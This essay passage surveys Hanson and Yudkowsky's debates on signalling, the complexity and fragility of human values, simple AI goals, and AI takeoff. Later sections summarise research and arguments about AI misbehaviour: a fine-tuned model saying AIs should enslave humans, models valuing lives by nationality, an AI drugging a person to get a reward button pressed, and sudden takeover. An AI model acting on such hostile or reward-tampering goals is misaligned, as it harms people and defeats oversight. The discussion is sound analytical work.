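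In January 2009 he connected near and far thinking with his account of hypocrisy. Overcoming Bias' *A Tale Of Two Tradeoffs* starts from a social mind's two jobs, making good decisions and presenting a good image. Two separate minds would have to agree well enough to fool outsiders. One mind can do both jobs with fewer resources by favouring accuracy where decisions matter and image where they don't. Near thoughts usually guide actions, so mistakes in them do more harm. Far thoughts have less effect on what a person does, but other people still hear them and judge the person by them.

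The distant future is an extreme case. Someone who is wrong about the year 2300 will never find out, as he would with tomorrow's weather, but his friends can admire his hopes for humanity today. Hanson later cited a study in which people gave idealistic answers when asked to describe their goals briefly, and more selfish ones when asked for detail.

The psychologists' experiments were about abstraction, and they don't show that far thinking evolved to improve anyone's image. One reader thought it simpler to suppose that a brain can't keep all its parts consistent. Another, commenting on Hanson's post *Far Idealism Puzzles*, pointed out that people need far thinking to set goals, so it must do more than support hypocrisy. In that post, Hanson listed several facts that did not fit his account and suggested that near and far were not the only influences on idealism.

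His warning about the future also applies to all sides. Depending on who his friends are, a person can impress them by predicting a catastrophe or by seeming sensible enough to doubt one. Hanson's own forecasts about AI relied on long-run trends, which is a habit of far thinking. The bias is a reason for everyone to be less confident about the distant future, but it doesn't show whose forecast is wrong.

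### Yudkowsky's boundary

Yudkowsky agreed that emotions exist because they once spread genes, but disagreed about what this implies for the people who have them. *Cynicism in Ev-Psych (and Econ?)* (Yudkowsky, 2009) imagines a man who loves his wife for her mind. An evolutionary psychologist who was mildly cynical about when love persists might want to check ten years later whether his opinion of her mind had fallen along with her looks, as judged by strangers. A more thorough cynic would say that he only ever wanted her body and made up the rest to seem committed. Yudkowsky thought Hanson usually started from the more cynical view and expected others to disprove it.

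He suspected that the two fields had different ideas of simplicity. Economists like to explain behaviour by a few selfish motives and a lot of clever calculation. Selection adds small, separate adaptations more easily than it builds one clever one. Yudkowsky wrote, "One simple way to signal quality X is by having quality X." If our ancestors preferred mates who would stay with them, real commitment was a simple way to be chosen. Faking it would have required a selfish calculation, a flattering story and some way to keep the two apart.

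He conceded to Hanson that people probably have simple drives that attract them to whatever wins admiration and make them avoid unflattering explanations of themselves. He therefore expected much cynicism to be justified. But a few days later he was equally suspicious of cynics, who he thought were often trying to look sophisticated.

Hanson replied in the comments that Yudkowsky had misunderstood him. He said he tended to write about distal causes, the remote reasons why a tendency exists, while Yudkowsky wrote about proximate ones, the thoughts and feelings that directly produce an action. Yudkowsky reminded him of an earlier exchange about Raymond Smullyan, who wrote logic puzzles in informal language. Yudkowsky had said that Smullyan wanted readers to understand the puzzles, and Hanson had answered that humans evolved to do what signals high status while believing in some nobler purpose.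 Hanson now explained that he had not meant that anyone makes elaborate mental plans. He added that Smullyan may well have wanted his readers to understand.

The next day, in *The Evolutionary-Cognitive Boundary*, Yudkowsky asked writers to use different words for evolutionary and cognitive causes. "People do X to signal Y" sounded to him like a claim about what people expect, consciously or not. For a claim about ancestors, he wanted writers to say that people are adapted to do X because it once signalled Y. One commenter illustrated the difference with two machines that answer the question "What is 2 + 3?" One adds the numbers, while the other always outputs 5 because its builder knew what the question would be. Both give the right answer, but only the first could also answer 11 + 7 correctly.

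Yudkowsky's example was the theory that managers are rude to their staff to signal status. If rudeness is an old adaptation, men might unknowingly be ruder when attractive women are watching. They might be just as rude when posting anonymously online, where rudeness can't help their reputation. If rudeness is a present strategy, conscious or not, its style should vary between cultures as clothes do, and people should be rudest in front of whoever they most want to impress.

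Hanson agreed that the distinction made sense but was less eager to use it. He wrote that most actions probably have causes of both kinds, and that people often need to discuss a behaviour before they know the proportions. Anna Salamon, another commenter, made this objection more precise with the example of the fear of heights. People evolved to acquire this fear easily, but it also depends partly on what they know about a particular cliff and partly on whether they have had a bad fall. She couldn't see how to label such a fear as either evolution's reason or the person's own.

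Yudkowsky answered that human minds are messy, but that this doesn't blur the distinction between a mind and the process that built it. Salamon accepted the distinction but asked whether every motive falls on one side of it. Her example suggests that some don't, so the distinction may not classify every motive. It still means that we can't infer a hidden motive from an evolutionary explanation alone.

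### Parental love and the corruption of power

Parental love is a good test because its evolutionary cause is obvious. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be very disturbed if parents felt no grief for a child they believed to be sterile, since their love would then depend on getting grandchildren. It didn't disturb him that selection had shaped grief in ancestral conditions, though more than ten years earlier he would have seen this as genes controlling people like puppets. He had come to think that love is real if the parent feels it unconditionally and has no ulterior motive, even an unconscious one.

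The grief study he relied on is too weak to show this, but adoption provides better evidence. In 2007 the sociologists Laura Hamilton, Simon Cheng and Brian Powell reported that American couples who adopted invested about as much in their children as couples raising their biological children. Adoptive parents know that the child doesn't carry their genes, so the finding shows that parental love can persist without any prospect of genetic descendants. It doesn't show that kinship never matters, because adoptive parents are unusual in having wanted a child badly enough to go through the adoption process.

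Power is a harder case because the behaviour looks like a plan. Yudkowsky's "Why Does Power Corrupt?" (October 2008) describes a young revolutionary who tells his tribe that its leaders are corrupt and that he would rule better. He believes it, and his sincerity helps him win. Once in charge, he enjoys power and comes to feel that he deserves some reward and his children deserve special help. He never had a plan, even an unconscious one, to seize power and abuse it. Many earlier rebels had followed the same course and left more descendants, who inherited the same feelings.

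A man with a hidden plan should behave differently before the revolution from a sincere man with an inherited taste for power. The first would avoid any promise that could restrain him later, while the second might help to write strict limits on the ruler's powers and then come to resent them. Experiments can show part of this change. In 2015 Samuel Bendahan and colleagues reported that leaders in games played for money took more at their group's expense when they had more followers and more freedom to choose. Leaders who had scored well for honesty behaved better at first, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power.

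This is evidence that power changes behaviour, and that the explanation isn't only that dishonest people gain power more often. It doesn't show that selection built a special mechanism for this change. A simpler explanation is that people with ordinary selfish desires take more when they can get away with it.

Yudkowsky considered the opposite puzzle in "Ethical Inhibitions", also from October 2008. If selection favours taking what one can, why do people feel unable to steal even when they think nobody will know? He suggested that people underestimate the risk. Suppose a thief gains one unit from a theft and loses 20 if caught. If he puts his chance of getting caught at 2 per cent, he expects to gain 0.6 units on average. If the real chance is 10 per cent, he will lose one unit on average. Selection responds to what happened to many thieves, so it could favour a feeling that stops people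 before they finish the calculation. An honest person could therefore have this feeling because past thieves were caught, without thinking about getting caught.

Based on the two posts, Yudkowsky advised people to distrust the conclusion that they should break the rules or seize power for everyone's good, because human brains evolved to reach it too easily. He limited this advice to humans, since a mind with a different history might not have the same weakness.

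### Telling a hidden motive from an ancestral cause

Psychologists have tested a similar question in rats. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made them ill after they ate the pellets somewhere else. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered pellets, they pressed it less because they had been pressing to get the pellets and no longer wanted them. Adams later found that rats with much more training kept pressing even after the pellets had been paired with illness. An action they had first used to get pellets had become a habit, which supports Hanson and Salamon's point that behaviour can be a mixture.

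The equivalent test for people is to remove the supposed benefit and see whether their behaviour changes. If relatives pay for extra treatment as a strategy for looking loyal, they should pay less when nobody can find out who paid. If they are acting on an evolved feeling, secrecy should make little difference. Hanson's evidence on medicine doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because people might neglect death rates in either case. He did note that people still try to attract mates with sport and expensive clothes, although medical tests and bank statements would be cheaper and more reliable. People following a flexible strategy would presumably have switched by now, so this looks more like an old adaptation.

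Commenters on Yudkowsky's post applied a similar test to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. Many people refuse $10 out of $100, even from a stranger they will never meet. One commenter suggested that people evolved to treat every deal as one of many, since in a small group a reputation for accepting bad offers would hurt them. Another answered that results vary widely between cultures. In one study, about half of the participants turned down even an offer of all the money. Such large differences suggest that people learn much of what they consider fair.

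A later experiment came closer to removing the audience. In 2013 Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi reported a study in which people rolled a die in private and were paid according to the number they reported, with higher numbers mostly paying more. They estimated that 39 per cent were completely honest, which is hard to explain as a calculated attempt to impress anyone. About 20 per cent lied as much as they could. Others lied less, claiming a number that paid well but not the most. These partial liars seem to have wanted the money without looking like liars, though nobody could have caught them. Their motive may have been an old concern for reputation still operating in private, or a wish to think well of themselves, and the experiment doesn't show which.

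Hanson was still arguing about this in 2017. In a post that Econlib (2017) quotes, he wrote that people eat because they are hungry, yet almost nobody objects to saying they eat for nutrition. He thought explanations based on signalling should be just as uncontroversial. Caplan disagreed and held that it matters greatly whether a motive is conscious. Hanson guessed, in a passage a reader quoted on Overcoming Bias, that people resist talk of signalling because it is mildly against social norms to signal on purpose.

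The comparison with hunger supports Yudkowsky's view better than Hanson's. A hungry man has no secret interest in nutrition, and he will happily eat food that provides none. If medicine is a show of care only in the way that eating is a search for nutrition, the people who pay for it have no hidden motive.

*The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), which Hanson wrote with Kevin Simler, makes the stronger claim that people's brains steer them toward selfish ends without their being aware of it. The elephant of the title is this selfishness, which the book argues we avoid noticing. Simler and Hanson followed Trivers in arguing that the main purpose of self-deception is to deceive others, whereas older theories held that it protects people's own feelings. The book repeats the argument about medicine but doesn't dismiss treatment. When the psychiatrist Scott Alexander accused Hanson of dismissing it,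 Hanson pointed him to a passage that calls modern medicine "often very effective" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Response to Hanson On Health Care*).

The book's evidence includes experiments on patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. When researchers showed the word "walk" to one patient's right hemisphere, he stood up. His left hemisphere, which controls speech, had not seen the word. Asked why he was getting up, he said he wanted a Coke. People can evidently invent a reason for their actions and believe it. But the real cause here was an instruction from the researchers, so the experiment doesn't show that the hidden causes of ordinary behaviour are usually selfish.

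In Conversations with Tyler's *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception* (2018), Hanson estimated that signalling makes up well over 90 per cent of behaviour in a rich society. Tyler Cowen suggested that people might simply enjoy these activities, since anything so common would have become part of what they want. Hanson said that most people may be happier not examining their motives, but that social scientists who recommend changes to institutions ought to know what those motives are.

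## The many human values and the case against a simple goal for AI

Hanson traced very different activities to a few motives, above all the wish to look good. Yudkowsky thought selection had left people with many separate desires, and between November 2007 and January 2009 he used this to argue that nobody could make a powerful AI safe by giving it one simple goal.

### Why selection left people with many desires

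In *Thou Art Godshatter*, posted on 13 November 2007, Yudkowsky asked why spreading their genes isn't people's only goal. A creature with only that goal would have sex only to reproduce, and would give up sweets as soon as they interfered with having descendants. A grandmother of this kind would look after her grandchildren until illness made her a burden on the family, and then kill herself. Natural selection favors only the spread of genes, so it might seem odd that it didn't produce such creatures.

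People sometimes told Yudkowsky that such a creature would starve because it would have no urge to eat. He answered that it would eat if it knew that starving animals have no young. It wouldn't need a separate drive of curiosity either, because it would investigate things for no particular reason if it knew that doing so was often useful.

But our ancestors didn't have this knowledge, and an early human who wanted to maximise inclusive fitness would have had little idea how. Genes could in principle have supplied the knowledge along with the goal, but only by rebuilding the whole brain at once. Animals had been learning from rewards such as sweetness for millions of years before any of them could plan far ahead. When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get what they already found rewarding. That took far fewer changes than replacing all the old rewards with a single new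 goal.

Natural selection has only one criterion, genetic fitness, but it gave humans a liking for sugar, love of their children, a desire for status, pleasure in music and much else. Yudkowsky called the result "godshatter", a word from Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which a dying godlike intelligence packs fragments of itself into a man's mind. He also called it "a thousand shards of desire".

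### Ends and means

A terminal value is something a person wants for itself, and an instrumental value is something wanted only as a means. A woman who is about to drive to a shop for chocolate will stay at home if she hears that it has sold out, because the drive had only instrumental value. Two days after the godshatter post, in "Terminal Values and Instrumental Values", Yudkowsky expressed the distinction in the terms of decision theory. A utility function *U* gives each possible outcome a score, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those scores, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

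EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*)

Here *a* is an action, *o* is an outcome, and P(*o* | *a*) is the chance that the action leads to the outcome. Suppose chocolate is worth 10 to the woman and the drive is worth −1. If the shop has an 80 per cent chance of having chocolate, driving there is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. If the chance falls to 5 per cent, it is worth −0.5. The probabilities differ between the two cases, but her terminal values, the scores in *U*, are the same.

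People want sex for its own sake, not only as a means to reproduction. Otherwise they would lose interest in it when they used a condom, as a shopper loses interest in an empty shop. Yudkowsky thought people also valued for their own sake many other things that natural selection had favoured as means.

### The argument against a simple goal

On 6 December 2007, after a month of preparatory posts, Yudkowsky published *Fake Utility Functions*. He kept meeting people who believed they had found the one simple goal that would make a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, turn out well. He thought he was partly to blame, because he had once called an AI's most basic goal its "supergoal" and some readers had looked for the grandest goal they could imagine.

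His argument against them, including steps that he set out more fully in other posts, is this:

1. Human values arose separately.
2. People don't derive them from one another. A mother doesn't need moral philosophy to love her daughter.
3. No short rule can therefore reproduce the judgements that people make with all of them.
4. An AI acts on the goal it has, even when its designers wanted something else.
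5. Leaving out one value can ruin the result, even if the goal includes all the others.
6. A simple goal is therefore unsafe for a powerful AI.

Yudkowsky's main example was the proposal that an AI should maximise complexity. A supporter might say that such an AI would protect a mother's love for her child because the relationship is so complicated. Yudkowsky replied that an AI maximising complexity would go on to look for something more complicated than a family. He also noted that a supporter who used a mother's love to recommend complexity must already value that love for reasons other than its complexity.

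He mentioned Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" to show what can happen when one value is missing. In the story, robots protect people so thoroughly that people can no longer run their own lives.

Having many separate values doesn't by itself show that no short rule could describe them. The digits of pi show no obvious pattern, yet a short program can produce as many of them as anyone wants. Yudkowsky claimed that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest program that produces them is long. He compared fitting them into a simple utility function to compressing a large computer file to 10 bits. Ten bits can distinguish only 1,024 possibilities, so he was surely right about anything that short. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, so whatever people inherit must fit into that, though culture adds more. He didn't estimate where human values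 lie between these limits.

### Whether something simple lies behind the values

Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner proposed in their 2022 essay "The shard theory of human values" that people may learn most of their values from a few simple rewards. A baby who finds juice rewarding becomes more likely to reach for it the next time they see some. Over the years, many such lessons could build up into an adult's values. Genes would have to supply only the rewards and a way of learning from them. A commenter on *Fake Utility Functions* had a similar idea and asked whether AIs could acquire morality from their upbringing, as people do.

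Yudkowsky answered this suggestion in "Detached Lever Fallacy" (July 2008), arguing that a kind upbringing works on a child because the child inherits a brain that responds to kindness in a particular way. A kitten can grow up in the same loving home without learning any of the family's morals. A machine would likewise need the right rewards and the right way of learning. But if Pope and Turner are correct, designers could try to reproduce the conditions in which people acquire their values, and those conditions might have a much shorter description than the values. Nobody yet knows how closely a machine would have to match a human child for this to work.

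The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different objection in the comments. Many utilitarians believe that only happiness is ultimately good for a person. They don't claim that people aim only at happiness, so the variety of human aims doesn't refute them. A man with a brain injury might sincerely try to make himself miserable, and his life would still go worse for it. Yudkowsky replied that he would refuse to have his brain rewired to enjoy an illusion of scientific discovery, and saw no reason to believe someone who told him that only happiness was good for him. Ord thought they had so far only exchanged intuitions. Evolution doesn't settle the disagreement, because it explains what people want and Ord was asking what is good for them. Ord agreed, though, that he would be very reluctant to give an AI happiness as its goal while he might be mistaken.

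Another reader, commenting on a later post, thought the many values were just implementation details. The reader argued that if engineers lost the scoring rule of the chess computer Deep Blue, which had about 8,000 parts, they could write another because they would still know the aim was to win. Someone replied that if Deep Blue had cared about the 8,000 parts for their own sake, its programmers' aim could not have replaced them. For humans, the simple aim behind the details would be to spread genes, which very few people want.

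### The mother in the burning building

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (24 November 2007) is about a man in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is inside a burning building. He has an Outcome Pump, an imaginary device with no mind, containing a small time machine that resets time unless the future turns out as the user specified. The user can also give each outcome its own chance of a reset. If heads has a 99 per cent chance of a reset and tails has a 1 per cent chance, a fair coin becomes 99 times as likely to land tails as heads.

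The device doesn't understand English, so the man holds up a photograph to identify his mother and sets the device to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The device also has a regret button and resets almost any future in which he presses it, but a burning beam falls on him before he can reach the button.

Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose that without the device the mother has about a 90 per cent chance of staying inside, a 10 per cent chance that a firefighter carries her 30 metres from the centre, and a one in a million chance that an explosion throws her 100 metres. If every extra ten metres makes the device ten times as likely to keep a future, it is ten billion times as likely to keep a future with the explosion as one where she stays inside, and the chance of an explosion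 rises to 99 per cent. If every ten metres only doubles the likelihood, the chance of an explosion stays below 0.1 per cent, but the chance of rescue is only 47 per cent, so she will probably stay inside. The stronger setting is more dangerous because it can make even very unlikely futures happen.

The man could try again and rule out explosions, but his mother might then fall from a window and break her neck. If he adds that she must survive, she might survive with terrible burns. He would also prefer a rescue that doesn't terrify her or leave her on a desert island. He would accept the death of the family dog, but would rather the dog lived. He makes each of these judgements when he thinks of the outcome, so he has no finished list to copy into the device, and he can't think of every outcome.

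Yudkowsky concluded, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." The claim is too strong for wishes in general. He exempted genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent, and people routinely make requests of one another without spelling out their morals. The claim is more convincing for a machine that can search a huge range of possible futures, since nobody can know beforehand which values it will need to choose among them.

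### An AI that only has to follow instructions

A commenter on *Fake Utility Functions* thought that interpreting instructions correctly was the only terminal goal an AI would need. Finding out what people mean would be an instrumental goal, so the AI would do research and ask questions whenever an instruction was unclear. Another commenter compared such an AI to an ordinary employee, who has a rough idea of what the boss wants and checks before doing anything the boss might dislike.

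Others replied that getting a machine to "interpret correctly" is most of the difficulty. Someone who asks a machine to get his grandmother out of a burning house wouldn't be satisfied with an ejector seat that killed her. To see why, the machine has to understand what he is thinking as well as what he said. One reader added that it could understand him perfectly and still have no motive to do what he wanted.

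The reply about motives is the better one. If a machine already has a good model of what people want, its goal can refer to that model without repeating everything in it, just as the short instruction "obey French law" refers to a very long set of laws. Yudkowsky allowed for this when he wrote that a person could safely tell some genies to do whatever that person should wish for. Designers would still have to make the machine's goal refer to the right part of its model.

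Instructions could also fail even if the machine tries to follow them. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that a superintelligence will probably have options that no human has imagined and that our concepts describe poorly. A commenter on *Fake Utility Functions* gave the example of an ant that can give orders to a person. The ant might forbid him to step on it, but it wouldn't think to forbid him to use a magnifying glass on it. Having the machine ask questions helps only while the people answering can understand the choice.

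Another commenter attacked the idea of a fixed utility function. An agent that judges every future by its present function will never knowingly adopt another, because doing so would lead it to work towards outcomes it now scores lower. That supports Yudkowsky's claim that an AI will act on the goal it has, but the commenter took it as a reason to build AIs whose values can change with experience. Wei Dai later pointed out that some programs have no utility function of the usual kind. A program that picks A over B, B over C and C over A can't be ranking the three by a single score. Yudkowsky's argument applies most strongly to AIs that consistently maximise something, and designers might build other kinds.

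### Explaining values without justifying them

It may seem arbitrary to want an AI to share human values if they are by-products of a mindless process. In *Is Science Killing The Soul*, a 1999 debate with Richard Dawkins, the psychologist Steven Pinker discussed a related worry, that parents' love is less pure if it evolved because children carry their parents' genes. He thought the worry came from misreading the metaphor of the selfish gene.

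Yudkowsky wrote *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* (17 July 2008) as a dialogue. One speaker asks how natural selection, which lets old elephants starve, could have produced creatures capable of love. The other explains it piece by piece. Parents who loved their children left more descendants. True friends gave stronger support than fair-weather allies, and people learned to tell them apart. People also gained influence by arguing about what everyone should do, and a few, such as Gandhi, came to believe very general principles and lived by them. The first speaker fairly objects that this last explanation could fit any behaviour.

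One speaker still finds it marvellous that selection happened to produce love and a sense of beauty. The other answers that he is judging the result by the values selection gave him, and that any creature would approve of the process that led to its own values, so there is no coincidence to explain. The dialogue calls the arrival of love a "moral miracle", meaning that it is wonderful by human standards but biologically unsurprising.

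Yudkowsky wrote that flowers evolved to attract bees by imitating the bees' mating signals. This is true only of certain orchids, but the error doesn't affect his main point.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that cruelty evolved as well as love, and he never argued that love is good because it evolved. People condemn their own cruelty by other standards they hold, such as sympathy and fairness. He thought people could find these standards only in human minds, and that no argument would persuade every possible mind to accept them.

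Some philosophers argue that the evolved origins of our values give us reason to revise them drastically, and Dale and Saad discuss these arguments in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. The arguments trouble people who believe in moral truths independent of any mind, since natural selection would not have favored our ancestors for noticing such truths. They have less force against Yudkowsky, who didn't look for a standard outside human minds. Dale and Saad also warn that an AI with human values might abandon those values if it found one of these arguments, or some other philosophical argument, convincing.

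### Why losing one value might ruin the future

*Value is Fragile*, from 29 January 2009, draws on most of Yudkowsky's earlier posts. He claimed that a future will contain almost nothing valuable unless it inherits human morals in detail, along with the standards people use to improve them. He would be happy with a galaxy full of strange beings whose lives he could never understand, but he expected that without those morals and standards the galaxy would more likely end up full of paperclips, or something equally pointless.

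He imagined minds that have nearly all human values but lack one:

- A mind that never gets bored might find the best possible experience and repeat it until the end of time.
- A mind that wants only the feelings of discovery and love might give itself those feelings without discovering or loving anything.
- A mind that doesn't value experience might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this was possible.

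Eleven days earlier, in *In Praise of Boredom*, he had named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities. He thought people might even want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these three.

Some readers expected any intelligent mind to dislike repetition, because trying new things is useful. Yudkowsky answered that it is useful only up to a point. Suppose a woman has 1,000 dinners ahead of her and plenty of restaurants to choose from. Each restaurant's quality is fixed and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and she decides in advance how many to try before settling on the best. If she tries *k* restaurants, the best will have an average quality of *k*/(*k* + 1), and her total enjoyment is highest when (*k* + 1)² is about twice the number of dinners. She should therefore try 44 restaurants and eat her remaining 956 dinners at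 the best one. With a million dinners, she should try about 1,400 restaurants, using less than 0.2 per cent of her dinners. Most people would get sick of the best restaurant long before their dinners ran out, because they want variety for its own sake.

If restaurants kept opening and closing, she would have to keep exploring, and several readers thought the real universe was more like that. One asked how a machine could be dull if it mastered space travel and took planets apart to make its paperclips. Such a machine might well be interesting to watch, but if nobody is watching and it enjoys nothing itself, it is hard to see what would make its work worthwhile.

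The damage from a missing value depends on how values combine. If there are 100 units of resources to divide among ten values, the ideal is to spend 10 on each, but an AI that lacks one value spends 11.1 on each of the other nine and nothing on the tenth. If the worth of the future is the sum of the square roots of these amounts, it falls from 31.6 to 30, a loss of 5 per cent. If it is the product of the amounts, it falls to zero. Humour may be more like the first case, since a future without jokes could still be good. Consciousness seems more like the second. Yudkowsky claimed only that more than one value is like the second case, and said that not every missing value would make the future worthless.

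Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied the problem mathematically in 2020. In their model, people care about several things that compete for limited resources, and an AI's goal leaves some of them out. Under fairly general conditions, an AI that pursues its goal hard enough eventually leaves people worse off. They also found that people can avoid this by having the AI limit its effects on whatever its goal leaves out, or by continuing to correct the goal.

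Hanson wrote in the comments that he had read all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with the conclusion. Wei Dai thought far more human values would survive if many AIs competed than if one controlled everything. Another commenter replied that this wouldn't help if an essential value was lost. A harder objection was that people differ from one another, so if small differences in values can ruin the future, a future shaped by other people's values might be terrible too. Yudkowsky expected that people horrified by such a future at first would soon get used to it.

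### What language models know about human values

A modern language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and usually then to follow instructions, would not suggest blowing up a building to rescue someone's mother. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (October 2023) that this should make Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) more optimistic.

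Barnett accepted that they had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. But he thought they had expected it to be hard to specify human values, and also hard to make an AI care about them. Specifying them meant producing a function that people can inspect and that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. He thought GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, had come close to solving the specification problem, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer. As evidence of MIRI's earlier view, he cited a 2017 talk by its director, Nate Soares. Soares had described the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods a room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron, as a fairly realistic picture of AI.

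Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't thought at any point since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. Getting something into an AI's preferences is a different task from getting it into its predictions, and he thought designers had only shaky methods for shaping preferences. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because it increases how much designers have to get into the preferences. In May 2024 he added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that its example wasn't an AI.

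Yudkowsky's original posts mostly support him. The Outcome Pump has no mind, and in 2006 he told Hibbard that a machine could do the wrong thing without being fooled. But others retold the argument less carefully. *Value is complex and fragile*, a 2012 introduction to AI risk, used the same example of a burning building and said of a mind unlike ours, "It wouldn't know what not to do." In 2010 Yudkowsky himself praised someone else's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. His colleague Rob Bensinger admitted that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to become so good with language so early. Barnett was therefore right that this ability had arrived sooner than they expected, in time for designers to use it.

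Commenters disagreed about how useful it was. One noted that a very short program can now ask a language model what is good. Another replied that a program that phoned a random person and asked could be just as short. Others thought this comparison unfair, because a language model is faster than a person on the phone and could be part of the AI's own reasoning.

A model that scores plans could also fail when a powerful AI relies on it. If the model badly overrates one plan in a million, an AI that searches a billion plans will find about a thousand of them, and they may get the highest scores. Yudkowsky added that designers can't connect a scoring function directly to an AI's motives. The score has to reach the AI through something physical, such as a person pressing a button, and a capable AI might drug the person to get the button pressed.

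Barnett concluded that the complexity of value shows only that AIs must learn human values, because programmers can't write them all down. That is a fair summary of what the complexity argument establishes by itself. GPT-4 doesn't refute the argument, because a model that answers moral questions well uses billions of learned numbers rather than a short rule.

It is also unclear whose values a model learns. In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, researchers asked a 2021 version of GPT-3 to summarise texts from different cultures, and its summary presented Australia's gun policy as a threat to liberty. That was an early model with little training in how to behave, but the question remains open, and researchers often avoid it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on giving AIs human values and found that most never defined values and instead relied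 heavily on people's preferences.

In a separate post, *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett went further and argued that GPT-4's ethical behaviour was probably genuine. He found it more plausible that good behaviour had generalised from its training than that it was hiding other motives. He added that this might not hold for AIs smarter than people.

Later experiments showed how easily such behaviour can change. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported training GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile answers to about 20 per cent of selected questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. *Nature* published the work in January 2026. The examples contained nothing about morality, so the model presumably knew as much about human values as before, yet it acted against them.

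Also in 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave language models many choices between pairs of outcomes. They found that larger models chose more consistently, as if they had a utility function, but that some valued people's lives differently according to nationality. Such results can depend on how researchers word the choices, but they suggest that a model may act on different values from the ones it would defend if asked.

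In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay from November 2025, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic lowered his estimate of the risk that training a model purely to predict text would produce an agent with aims of its own. He had put the risk at 5 to 10 per cent, but larger models had shown little sign of it, and he now put it at 1 to 5 per cent. In practice, the main problem had been models that took on the character of someone with bad values. He considered these cases easy because people could see that the character was bad. One reader doubted that such cases would get much harder, since models learn these characters from human writing, which contains no real examples of a superintelligence.

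## Evolution as evidence on how fast AI will improve

A badly chosen goal does the most damage in an AI powerful enough to shape the future by itself. In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on Overcoming Bias whether one AI could gain that much power suddenly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts, along with a few from June 2008 in which the argument began. They used "foom" to mean a very fast takeoff, in which an AI rises far above human ability within weeks or hours.

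Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. Hanson expected emulations of human brains to come first, while Yudkowsky expected people to write an AI directly. They differed most about whether a single hand-written AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent. Both cited the history of life to support their views.

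### Yudkowsky's case: a process that redesigns itself

In "Optimization and the Singularity" (June 2008), Yudkowsky distinguished an optimisation process from the things it produces. Natural selection produced cats, which are enormously complicated, through a short cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection. A better cat doesn't improve that cycle, and very few products of selection ever have. Cells, DNA and sex did. Sex, for example, let selection try new combinations of existing genes. Biologists divide the history of life by these changes, but Yudkowsky thought a good programmer would come up with ideas like them in the first ten minutes.

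For a long time, animal brains had little effect on this history. A beaver can't work out how to build a hive, and whatever a cat learns is lost when it dies. Humans can design almost anything and pass on what they learn through language and writing, so they can do in years what takes natural selection millions of years. But people have not redesigned the brain, which is much the same as it was in the first farmers. Thomas Bayes could not rewrite his own brain to follow Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. An AI that understood its own program could change the part that does the thinking, and the improved version could then look for further changes. Yudkowsky argued that this would be unlike anything that had happened since life began.

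Yudkowsky's precedent was the origin of life, the subject of "The First World Takeover" (19 November 2008). If the chance that a self-copying molecule forms by accident in a given place is 10⁻³⁰, and the first one makes ten billion copies, someone examining places at random becomes ten billion times as likely to find one. Yudkowsky thought the errors in the copies mattered far more than the number of copies. Some of the faulty copies were better at copying themselves, so each round of trial and error started from the best designs so far. An observer who had watched only stars and planets for nine billion years would have had no trend from which to predict a squirrel. Everything alive today descends from that beginning. Hanson replied that he disagreed with nothing important in this history.

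Four days later, in *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky imagined an argument about early humans between two observers who have never seen an intelligence. The believer predicts that brains will one day take only centuries to design complex machines. The sceptic answers that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing this, and that hand axes hardly compare with a dividing cell. The sceptic also asks how brains could build anything without ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins. The believer can only say that brains will think of a way. He struggles to explain why they should be so fast, and finally suggests that they can learn from a few designs what many untried designs would be like.

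The sceptic then asks why only humans should take off. Chimpanzees share 95 per cent of their genes with humans, so the sceptic expects them to be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas. The believer replies that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than anything it can offer in return is worth. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, posted the next day, Yudkowsky guessed that one improvement had led to another in our ancestors, until there was effectively a break between them and chimpanzees.

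The dialogue is a good warning against dismissing a forecast because it sounds absurd. It doesn't show that the forecast about AI is likely, since someone could write a similar dialogue about an invention that failed. When a reader asked how the dialogue was not a superficial analogy, the reply was that it was, and that the debate would be over if the analogy proved anything.

### Whether self-improvement must explode or stall

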